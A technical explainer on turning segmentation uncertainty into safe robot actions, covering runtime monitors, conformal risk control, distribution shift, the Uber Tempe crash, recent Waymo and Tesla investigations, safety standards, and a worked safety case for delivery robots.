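γ-SSL gives each pixel either a class or the mark "uncertain", but a robot can't brake for one pixel. Further software has to turn millions of marks into a decision, and each step can lose a real hazard or create a false one.

### From a score to the brakes

Designs differ, but most robots need something like these steps:

1. Software joins neighbouring suspicious pixels into regions and drops the smallest ones as noise. A child far down the road may be small enough to go with them.
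2. It raises an alarm for the frame if a region lies in the robot's path. If a bump tilts the camera, a crate can seem several metres further away than it is.
3. A tracker links alarms from successive frames and confirms an object after several sightings. A region that flickers may never reach that number.
4. The planner looks for a route around the object. It also needs a rule for uncertain ground. Treating such ground as free ignores the warning, while treating it as a wall may leave no route.
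5. If no safe route remains, the robot falls back on a simpler behaviour such as stopping, which may come too late or be dangerous in itself.

A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 an hour. A runtime monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of those frames raises 36 false alarms an hour.

Tracking can filter out brief false alarms, but a shadow that looks like an object in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Suppose the robot brakes only after alarms in three successive frames. If the errors are independent, it brakes needlessly about once in 28,000 hours. If the false alarms come in runs of ten frames, there are 3.6 runs an hour and the three-frame rule removes none of them. In both cases, the rule delays braking for a real object by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h.

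Misses also persist from frame to frame. A detector that finds an obstacle in 90% of frames will almost certainly find it within 20 frames if its errors are independent, but if a crate looks like asphalt, the detector may miss it in all 20. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that training shuffles images from many trips and weather conditions, while a vehicle on one trip may meet only one kind of weather. They consider it a largely open problem to detect harmful shifts during a trip without assuming that inputs are independent.

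### The price of a false stop

Let p be the probability that something ahead is a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_stop, where C_stop is the cost of a needless stop, and driving on has an expected cost of p · C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of hitting the hazard. Braking is cheaper when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss).

For a delivery robot on a pavement, a collision might be 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so the robot should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%. On a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash, the ratio might be only 10, which raises the threshold to 9%.

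A quantile threshold fixes the rate of alarms regardless of how serious each mistake would be, so a builder who wants to weigh the consequences of mistakes needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. Those probabilities must also refer to the hazard itself, because a network's output may be quite uncertain between kerb and pavement when neither would hurt anyone.

The consequences also depend on how rare hazards are. If a robot meets one unknown obstacle every 100 hours and raises 36 false alarms an hour, it raises 3,600 false alarms for each real obstacle. An operator monitoring 100 such robots would receive an average of one false alarm per second.

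### Risk and coverage

Selective segmentation lets the network leave a pixel unlabeled when its score indicates too much uncertainty. Coverage is the share of pixels the network labels, and risk is the error rate on those pixels. In the earlier example of 100,000 pixels, labeling every pixel gives 100% coverage and 10.4% risk. A confidence threshold of 0.9 lowers coverage to 80% and risk to 3%.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for three networks trained on Cityscapes. They scored each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the typical outputs for its predicted class, not by softmax confidence. They defined risk as 1 minus the intersection over union, so it also counts parts of a class that the network missed.

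The example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives each network's coverage at a risk of 15%. The two DeepLabv3+ networks have different encoders.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
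| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On BDD100K, keeping half of the pixels would require a permitted risk of 28.6%, even with the best network. Distance from the training cities explains only part of the difference between datasets. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling rules, but A2D2 divides some classes more finely, and some BDD100K cameras point in other directions.

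These results are a best case, because the researchers spaced the thresholds separately for each image, between its own smallest and largest distance. They describe this as infeasible in live use. With PSPNet, stricter rejection even raised the risk on several datasets, because the filter removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

### Which pixels the filter rejects

A low average risk can hide the errors that matter most. In the same example, the risk is 3% over all accepted pixels but 81% over the accepted pixels that show people, and many of the rejected pixels may be harmless outlines.

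In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues recorded Lisbon streets with cameras on bicycles and trained three evidential networks to label pixels as path, obstacle or background. They set a separate uncertainty threshold for each class, choosing the loosest one that kept the error among accepted calibration pixels within a target.

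With a target of 1%, the network based on DINOv2 had an error of 0.5% on accepted path pixels and 37% on accepted obstacle pixels, even after rejecting a third of the obstacle pixels. SegFormer's error was 0.6% on obstacle pixels, but its reported error on path pixels was 98%. The test images came from the same city as the calibration images.

The exact figures need caution. The DINOv2 network's precision on obstacles was 84%, so at most 16% of its obstacle labels were wrong before the filter rejected any. Even if the filter had accepted every wrong label, the error among accepted pixels could not have exceeded 24%, so the two results can't both describe the same predictions. The results on COCO photographs are less extreme but also miss the target. With a 1% target, the filter rejected at least 70% of the pixels of people, and 7% to 9% of those it accepted were wrong.

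Badjie and colleagues explain why stricter rejection of uncertain pixels may not help. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels as obstacle and 900 of those labels are right. If the filter rejects 500 uncertain pixels that were all labeled correctly, the error rate among the remaining 500 is 20%, up from 10% before filtering.

### Conformal risk control

A stronger method chooses the threshold so that the average loss on future images provably stays below a limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with n labelled calibration images not used in training. Increasing a setting λ makes the system more cautious. For example, the robot could flag every pixel whose obstacle probability is at least 1 − λ. The loss Lᵢ(λ) could then be the share of obstacle pixels in image i that the robot fails to flag.

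The loss must never rise as λ grows, and it must have an upper limit B, here 1. For a target α, the rule picks the smallest λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, the losses can total at most 4, so the robot can miss an average of at most 4.0% of the obstacle pixels per calibration image. With 18 images, the term B/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5%, so the robot has to flag every pixel.

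The rule guarantees that the expected loss on the next image is at most α, provided the n + 1 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The rule adds B as if the next image had the worst possible loss, so its λ is at least as cautious as the least cautious λ that keeps the true average loss over all n + 1 images within α. Since the next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that less cautious setting equals their expected average loss, which is at most α. More caution can only lower the loss, so the same bound holds for the rule's λ.

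In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits. The guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, because the rule uses only the order of its scores. It also holds if the network ranks pixels poorly, though the robot then flags more of them.

Badjie and colleagues limited the error among accepted pixels. This error can rise as the filter gets stricter, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail by almost any amount for such losses. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes another method, which relies on the chosen setting being stable when one example changes.

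### What the average permits

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the expectation is taken over the calibration images as well as the new one. An unlucky calibration set can therefore result in a robot whose average loss is above the target. Even with a typical set, missing 5% of obstacle pixels on average could mean that the robot misses every obstacle in one image out of 20. Like other pixel-based measures, this one also gives large objects more weight than small ones.

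The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, since a robot that flags every pixel has a loss of zero. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviewed conformal methods for object detection and found only one study, on nodules in lung scans, that reported false positives at its guaranteed detection rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) states more generally that the method "can certify but not overcome the limits of the underlying model".

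A planner can use a conformal bound directly. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges the shape of each detected obstacle until it contains the obstacle's true points with a chosen probability, and the controller keeps the robot outside the enlarged shape.

However, a path spans many time steps. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, notes that its guarantee for a moving obstacle's position holds separately at each step. To cover N steps together, the engineer must divide the permitted error by N, which enlarges the safety margins. For a permitted error of 5% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the minimum number of recorded obstacle paths rises from 19 to 399.

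### When the shift breaks the guarantee

Calibration images from dry streets are not exchangeable with an image from fog, so the theorem doesn't apply to the fog image. The robot could miss 5% of obstacle pixels in dry weather and 30% in fog without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee on the robot's detector can therefore fail under the same shift that the robot needs to detect.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for arbitrary shifts that adds a penalty to α based on the total variation distance between the calibration images and the new one. Dry and foggy images hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound does not rule out a total miss.

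They can do better under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Each calibration image then gets a weight w(x), the ratio of how common such an image is in the new conditions to how common it is in the old ones. The rule becomes

(Σᵢ w(xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B) / (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α,

where x is the new image. Suppose the 99 calibration images have weights of 0.5 and a foggy image has a weight of 50. The term for the new image alone contributes 50/99.5, or about 0.5, so no setting meets a target of 5% and the robot must flag everything. This is safe but tells the planner only that the image is unusual.

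The weights are also hard to obtain. An engineer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old images from unlabelled new ones, but the proof assumes the exact weights. If the calibration set could never have contained an image like the new one, no finite weight exists. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that large weights may require many more calibration images, and that capping them generally biases the risk estimate. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026), a study of medical scans, warns that correcting for changed inputs may not be enough if the relation between image and label has also changed, as it would if a new object class appeared on the road.

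Yin (2026), in *RALC*, avoids the problem by placing the guarantee on familiar conditions. An engineer who retrains a network for rain and darkness may introduce errors in dry daylight. Yin's method uses the new network's labels only at some pixels, chosen mainly by how much more confident the new network is than the old one. Each replaced label can add at most one error, so the number of replacements serves as the worst-case loss for that image. The method makes as many replacements as possible while

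(errors added on the n calibration images) + (replacements in the new image) ≤ (n + 1)α.

With 10 calibration images and a budget of 9,694 pixels per image, about 1% of the picture, the total may reach 106,600 pixels. A rule that adopts or rejects the update for a whole image must count every pixel where the networks disagree, so it rejects many useful updates. A SegFormer network tested on 500 BDD100K images taken in bad weather or at night had an mIoU of 32.6% before the update, 33.8% with the whole-image rule, 37.0% with Yin's method and 41.4% with the full update.

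The added errors on dry daytime images averaged 15% of the budget. The improvement in bad weather is not guaranteed, because every calibration image shows a dry day. The method's advantage also depends on having few calibration images. With 250, both rules adopted the full update.

### A bicycle robot

A robot can use confidence to decide how much each observation should change its map, rather than rejecting pixels outright. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a two-wheeled robot that rode a mountain-bike trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 metres per second. A frozen DINOv3 network turns the camera image into features. A small decoder labels the pixels and also reconstructs the features from a compressed version. Confidence is the similarity between the original and reconstructed features, and it should be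 low for things unlike the training images.

The researchers trained this perception system and two ordinary networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B0, on 200 Cityscapes images with the classes merged into three, then tested them on obstacle photographs from Lost and Found. The system labelled 35% of obstacle pixels as traversable, compared with 60% for DeepLabV3+ and 69% for SegFormer-B0. The researchers call this the false-positive rate, although for a robot these errors are missed hazards.

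The comparison also does not test the confidence score, because it covers the labels before any filtering. Part of the advantage may come from features that suit training with few labels, since in a separate test on off-road images, the gap between the systems narrowed as labels were added.

They report that the new confidence score reached a 95% true-positive rate at a threshold of 0.72, while both softmax baselines needed a threshold of 1.0, which leaves no room for adjustment. The 0.72 is a position on the score's scale, not an error rate. To judge the filter, a builder would also need to know how much ordinary road it rejects at that threshold.

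On the robot, each 10-centimetre cell of the map stores a traversability value v and an amount of evidence W. A new observation o with pixel confidence c_p at distance d changes the cell by

v ← v + (c / (c + W)) · (o − v), where c = c_p / (1 + (d/r)⁴).

The constant r was 3 metres in the indoor tests. The robot then adds c to W, up to a maximum of 4, and ignores observations with a pixel confidence below 0.5.

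Suppose a cell has the value 1 (traversable) and the maximum evidence. The camera now sees an obstacle there (o = 0) from 3 metres away with a confidence of 0.9. Then c is 0.45, and v falls only to 0.90. If the distance stayed the same, v would fall below 0.5 after seven frames, or 0.23 seconds at 30 frames per second. At 5 metres per second, the robot covers 1.2 metres in that time.

This weighting worked well indoors. The map stayed consistent over 130 laps of a small, tight circuit, whereas without the weighting, poor predictions from fast turns gradually corrupted it. But ignoring low-confidence observations can hide obstacles. If the network is unsure about a crate, the map cell keeps its old value, and if that value was "traversable", the robot has no warning. On the trail, the robot also filled unobserved cells from their neighbours, which could extend the mapped trail across something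 it had not recognized.

Familiar surroundings can also change quickly. On the trail, new leaves and flowers appeared between 8 and 24 April, and the share of the driven path that the map marked as untraversable rose from 3% to 12%. The team recorded new footage and retrained the decoder. Of 79 runs over four days, 77 ended in a fall, and the longest run covered 242 metres. Many falls happened because the robot had difficulty balancing over obstacles, so the number of falls does not measure how well the perception system worked.

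### Whether the error harms the task

The researchers corrupted the map during training so that the bicycle's control policy would learn to handle labeling mistakes. They flipped 4% of the labels at random, sometimes marked whole rows as off the trail, and made errors more common further away. This training can help the policy tolerate scattered errors, which makes the same segmentation network safer to use. The policy had less practice with whole obstacles marked as trail, though the map also records height, and such obstacles may show up in the height data.

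Sinha and colleagues argue that robot builders should judge unfamiliar inputs by such effects on the whole system. Their example is a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed and a nearby tree. The bird is less likely to cause a collision, although it may be the more unusual input. A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can't identify which missed object is more dangerous. It would also need data on the drone's route, its speed and how the planner would respond to the missing object.

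Clay matters to the delivery robot mainly when it lies in the robot's path. A builder could test whether uncertain labels matter by replacing them with each plausible alternative and running the planner again. If the chosen path is safe in every case, the robot doesn't need to respond to the uncertainty. The test is unreliable if the true class is not among the alternatives, or if the network is confidently wrong and never marks the pixels as uncertain.

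This view is more useful for deciding when to act, but it is harder to turn into something measurable. Sinha and colleagues offer research questions rather than a working detector, and they think it is virtually impossible to prove safety without restrictive assumptions about the robot's surroundings.

### Slowing, stopping, other sensors and people

After a monitor raises an alarm, the robot must still choose an action. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger, and suggest that the vehicle proceed with caution.

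Slowing down is often the least disruptive response. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing also gives the camera more frames per metre and a closer view before the robot has to decide. Slowing suits brief or doubtful alarms, but it only delays the collision if the network labels the crate as road at every distance.

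Stopping protects a slow robot on a pavement fairly well. Elsewhere it can create a new hazard. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands on a busy road because its sensors have become unreliable. The bicycle robot falls over unless it actively balances, and outdoors a person had to press a joystick button to make it stand still. Builders therefore need to test the fallback in the bad conditions that trigger it.

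Another sensor can provide evidence that the camera network lacks. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that look for contradictions between successive frames, between two cameras, or between a camera and a laser scanner. One monitor used laser measurements to find the edges of the road and checked the segmentation against them. A laser scanner can detect a crate by its height, however the network classifies it, but it would not detect soft clay level with the path. Heavy fog can also degrade both sensors at once.

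People can judge situations that no one planned for, but they need time to understand the scene. A robot that can wait safely can ask for help, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 metres if an operator took 10 seconds to respond. Rahman and colleagues also describe a system that used earlier visits to predict how well a pedestrian detector would perform at each place, and allowed the robot to drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. This avoids sudden handovers but does not help in a place the robot has never visited.

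A slow delivery robot could sensibly reduce speed at the first alarm, then check the region with another sensor, and stop and call a person if the doubt remains. A motorway vehicle needs a different plan, because stopping in its lane may be the most dangerous option.

### Robots without a segmentation stage

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements, so there is no map of pixel classes to check. Its builders need to know whether the next action will help complete the task, and high confidence in an action does not by itself show that it will.

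*VLAConf* (2026) computes how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations and, separately, learns a probability of success from task outcomes. This keeps familiarity separate from calibration, as a segmentation system should. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the model's own action confidence on task outcomes, without an extra detector. It concludes that engineers must evaluate confidence and control performance together. For example, a policy that fails nine times out of ten and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but too unreliable to use.

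*CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches for objects in unfamiliar buildings. The method uses a vision-language model's scores to build a set of possible actions, much as a segmentation system might list the possible classes of a pixel. If the set contains several actions, the robot could look again or ask for help. *SentryVLA* (2026) describes related methods that use a model's internal uncertainty to decide when to request help.

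Distribution shift remains a problem because a kitchen with different cupboards may not be exchangeable with the calibration kitchens, and each action changes what the robot sees next. Labels are also scarcer because a whole attempt at a task yields only one success or failure. If 100 attempts fall evenly into ten confidence bins, each bin has ten outcomes. At an 80% success rate, the standard error in each bin is about 13 percentage points, so a builder would notice only severe overconfidence.

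## Accidents, standards and the case for deployment

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The system combined a laser scanner, radar and cameras, and it classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if unknown, "other".

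The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of how the system classified the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
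| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the system changed the woman's class, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as standing still.

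At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away. Steady braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, below the system's limit of 7, would have stopped it within that distance. At 1.2 seconds, when the system first placed the "bicycle" fully in the car's path, avoiding a collision already required harder braking than the limit allowed. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds.

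The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme and needless manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator until the second had passed. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

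The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB does not attribute the crash to miscalibration, and its timeline contains no confidence values.

The crash is relevant here because the system classified the object as unknown several times, and this made the car drive less cautiously. A planner that treats unknown objects as stationary can do worse than one that mistakes them for pedestrians. The constant switching between classes was also a sign of uncertainty that a planner could have used to slow the car.

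The car was also still within its operational design domain (ODD). It was on a mapped route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, on a dry, lit road and within the permitted speed. But its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

An independent system might have prevented the death. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and to allow maximum braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact.

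### Two recalls and an investigation in 2026

Waymo recalled its fleet of driverless cars after one of them, with nobody inside, met flood water on 20 April 2026 on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The car's response was wrong, so a better detector would not have helped.

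On the same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, while developing a permanent remedy. A delivery company could likewise keep its robots off paths that turn to soft clay after rain.

In another recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, so perception may not account for every case.

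The clusters of five and seven show that cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so a thousand cars do not provide a thousand independent tests. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, without waiting for a confident label.

The third case concerns a runtime monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-based driver-assistance system, includes software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis,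 a later update might have affected three of the crashes. NHTSA describes these results as concerns rather than a final finding, and has moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how the monitor works, including which conditions the system cannot recognize and how it identifies the others, for example with confidence scores (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency also requested several time intervals, including how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity after it comes into view and how long it takes for the driver to get an alert. AUROC does not measure time, so a monitor could rank clear and obscured images almost perfectly and still warn the driver too late.

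### What the standards ask for

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, is an international standard for hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a system can't correctly perceive its surroundings. Engineers must identify the conditions that could trigger such hazards and specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then evaluate known scenarios and estimate the risk from unknown ones, using evidence such as long road tests. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict its use or have it hand over control.

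The 2022 edition added a clause on activities after release, such as monitoring incidents in the field. It is still the current edition, although ISO had a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument. The document's topics include uncertainty, the choice of metrics and thresholds, field data and renewed approval after retraining.

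The US standards organization UL takes a similar approach to vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The standard prescribes the topics the argument must address. The third edition added requirements for the safety case after an incident.

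UL Standards & Engagement gives an example of how a safety case might deal with pedestrians through two actions, "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". Both actions depend on the robot detecting the pedestrian, so a builder could prove that the robot always performs them and still have no evidence about the pedestrians it fails to detect.

None of the three documents sets a general limit on calibration error, so the builder has to choose and defend the measures and thresholds. A universal limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) would make little sense, since its value depends on how the builder measures it.

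Both ISO documents apply to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so a delivery robot on the pavement seems to fall outside them, though its builder can still use their methods. UL 4600 is a closer fit because its scope includes maintenance vehicles and light drones.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes cars and other motor vehicles that need EU type approval, but a delivery robot without such approval would normally count as machinery. The regulation requires that a supervisor be able to stop autonomous mobile machinery remotely. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network that the builder freezes before release.

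The EU's AI Act sets further duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An amendment, reported in *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For type-approved cars, the Act leaves most of the detail to vehicle legislation. A robot's builder needs to check how the amended Act and the Machinery Regulation divide the duties between them. Neither law sets a numerical limit on calibration error.

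### A safety argument for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run 100 delivery robots in one city district, each for ten hours a day at up to 1.5 metres per second. All the figures in this example are invented. The company claims that in a million hours of daylight service, the fleet will:

- hit people at most 50 times,
- hit unknown objects at most 600 times,
- get stuck on soft ground at most 1,000 times.

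The company could test the claim about people by letting the robots drive. If n hours pass without a collision, the true rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 50 per million hours would therefore take 60,000 hours without a collision, or two months of full service. This would expose the public to an unproven robot, so the company needs other evidence first.

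For each hazard, the company estimates the number of harmful events as

E · m · (q + (1 − q) · f).

Here E is the number of encounters per million hours, and m is the share of encounters in which the network labels the hazard as free ground. The monitor misses a share q of those errors. When it raises an alarm, the fallback, such as stopping, fails in a share f of cases. Hazards that the network labels correctly need separate evidence about the planner and the brakes.

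| Hazard | Encounters (E) | Network errors (m) | Monitor misses (q) | Fallback failures (f) | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dry weather | 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 22 |
| Person, heavy rain | 100,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 2% | 157 |
| Unknown object | 10,000 | 20% | 25% | 1% | 515 |
| Soft ground | 1,000 | 90% | 80% | 1% | 722 |

To support an error rate of 0.01% for detecting people in dry weather, the company needs about 30,000 test encounters without a miss. These must be separate encounters, not 30,000 frames of the same few people. The company should also report results separately for groups such as children and wheelchair users, because a good average could hide a high error rate for a small group.

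**Changed conditions.** Only 5% of encounters with people happen in heavy rain, but they account for 88% of the collisions. The total for both rows is 179, above the limit of 50, so the company excludes heavy rain from the ODD. But heavy rain can start during a delivery, and excluding it from the ODD does not by itself protect the people near the robot. To stay within the limit, the robots must avoid at least 83% of the encounters in heavy rain, and the company must show that its weather forecasts and rain sensors achieve this.

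The company also needs a rule for deciding which conditions are familiar enough to include. Henriksson and colleagues treat a test set as familiar if some rejection threshold keeps the network's risk and coverage within their example requirements. The company could apply such a rule to drizzle, low sun or a neighbouring district. But Henriksson and colleagues point out that their requirements concern only the network, and that a complete perception system would have to meet stricter ones.

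**Unknown objects.** The company places 1,000 different unfamiliar objects in front of the robot. The network labels 200 of them as free ground, and the monitor misses 50 of the 1,000. If all 50 are among the 200 mislabelled objects, q is 25%. Using the overall miss rate of 5% instead would wrongly reduce the estimate from 515 harmful events to 119. The two kinds of failure are likely to coincide when the monitor uses the network's own features.

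Even a test with 1,000 objects supports the figure only if those objects resemble the ones people will leave on the pavement. No test can establish this in advance, so the argument should include it as an assumption that field data can contradict.

The network mislabels nearly all soft ground, and the monitor misses most of those errors. The claim still holds because soft ground is rare and the limit is generous, but this is weak support. If a wet spring doubled the number of encounters, the estimate would rise to 1,444 and exceed the limit, even with the same network and monitor. Closing certain paths after rain would be more dependable than hoping for a better detector.

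**Fallback tests.** Hammam (2026) writes in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, that detecting unfamiliar objects is useful because the vehicle can then plan more conservatively or call on a person. The quality of this fallback therefore limits the benefit of any monitor. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails to stop safely less than 1% of the time, the company needs about 300 test stops without a failure, including stops on wet slopes with a full load. It must also test what happens when a robot stops in the middle of a crossing, where waiting for help may be dangerous.

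The argument should also cover false stops, although they do not appear in the formula. Too many would put the company under pressure to raise the threshold or add a delay, as Uber did with its one-second pause. Either change would invalidate the figures for q and f, so the company should measure false stops with the settings it will use in service.

### What a low calibration error adds

Suppose temperature scaling lowers the network's ECE on dry streets from 5% to 1%. The labels stay the same, so m does not change. If the monitor uses a quantile threshold and the pixels keep their order, q does not change either. The fallback rate f depends mainly on the brakes and the situation. All four estimates in the table therefore stay the same.

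Misses can also be too rare to noticeably change the ECE. If the network confidently mislabels a person who occupies 2,000 pixels in one image out of 10,000, the ECE rises by only about 0.0000001, but that error rate produces the 22 collisions in the first row.

Better calibration on dry streets helps a planner weigh possible harm against the drawbacks of stopping, but only on similar streets. The expected calibration error is also too coarse for this decision. If the robot should brake at a collision probability of 0.1%, an average gap of 1 percentage point is ten times that threshold. The company would have to check the probabilities near the threshold separately for each hazard.

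### Data that would reopen the case

The estimates are predictions, so the company can decide before launch which observations would make it restrict or suspend the service:

- **Collisions above the claimed rate.** At the limit of 50 per million hours, the chance of three or more collisions with people in the first 10,000 hours is only 1.4%. Three would be a good reason to stop the fleet after ten days.
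- **An event that no row covers.** One is enough. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood and decided on a recall four days later.
- **More encounters than expected.** The argument assumes one unknown object per robot every 100 hours. New building work could multiply this.
- **A change to the system.** A retrained network, a new camera or a different threshold can alter m and q, so the old tests no longer apply.

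The company can't rely on alarm logs alone for this, because an object that both the network and the monitor miss triggers no alarm. It also has to review random samples of ordinary footage and look for near misses. Its ability to find the relevant events is part of the evidence. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from searching for crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.
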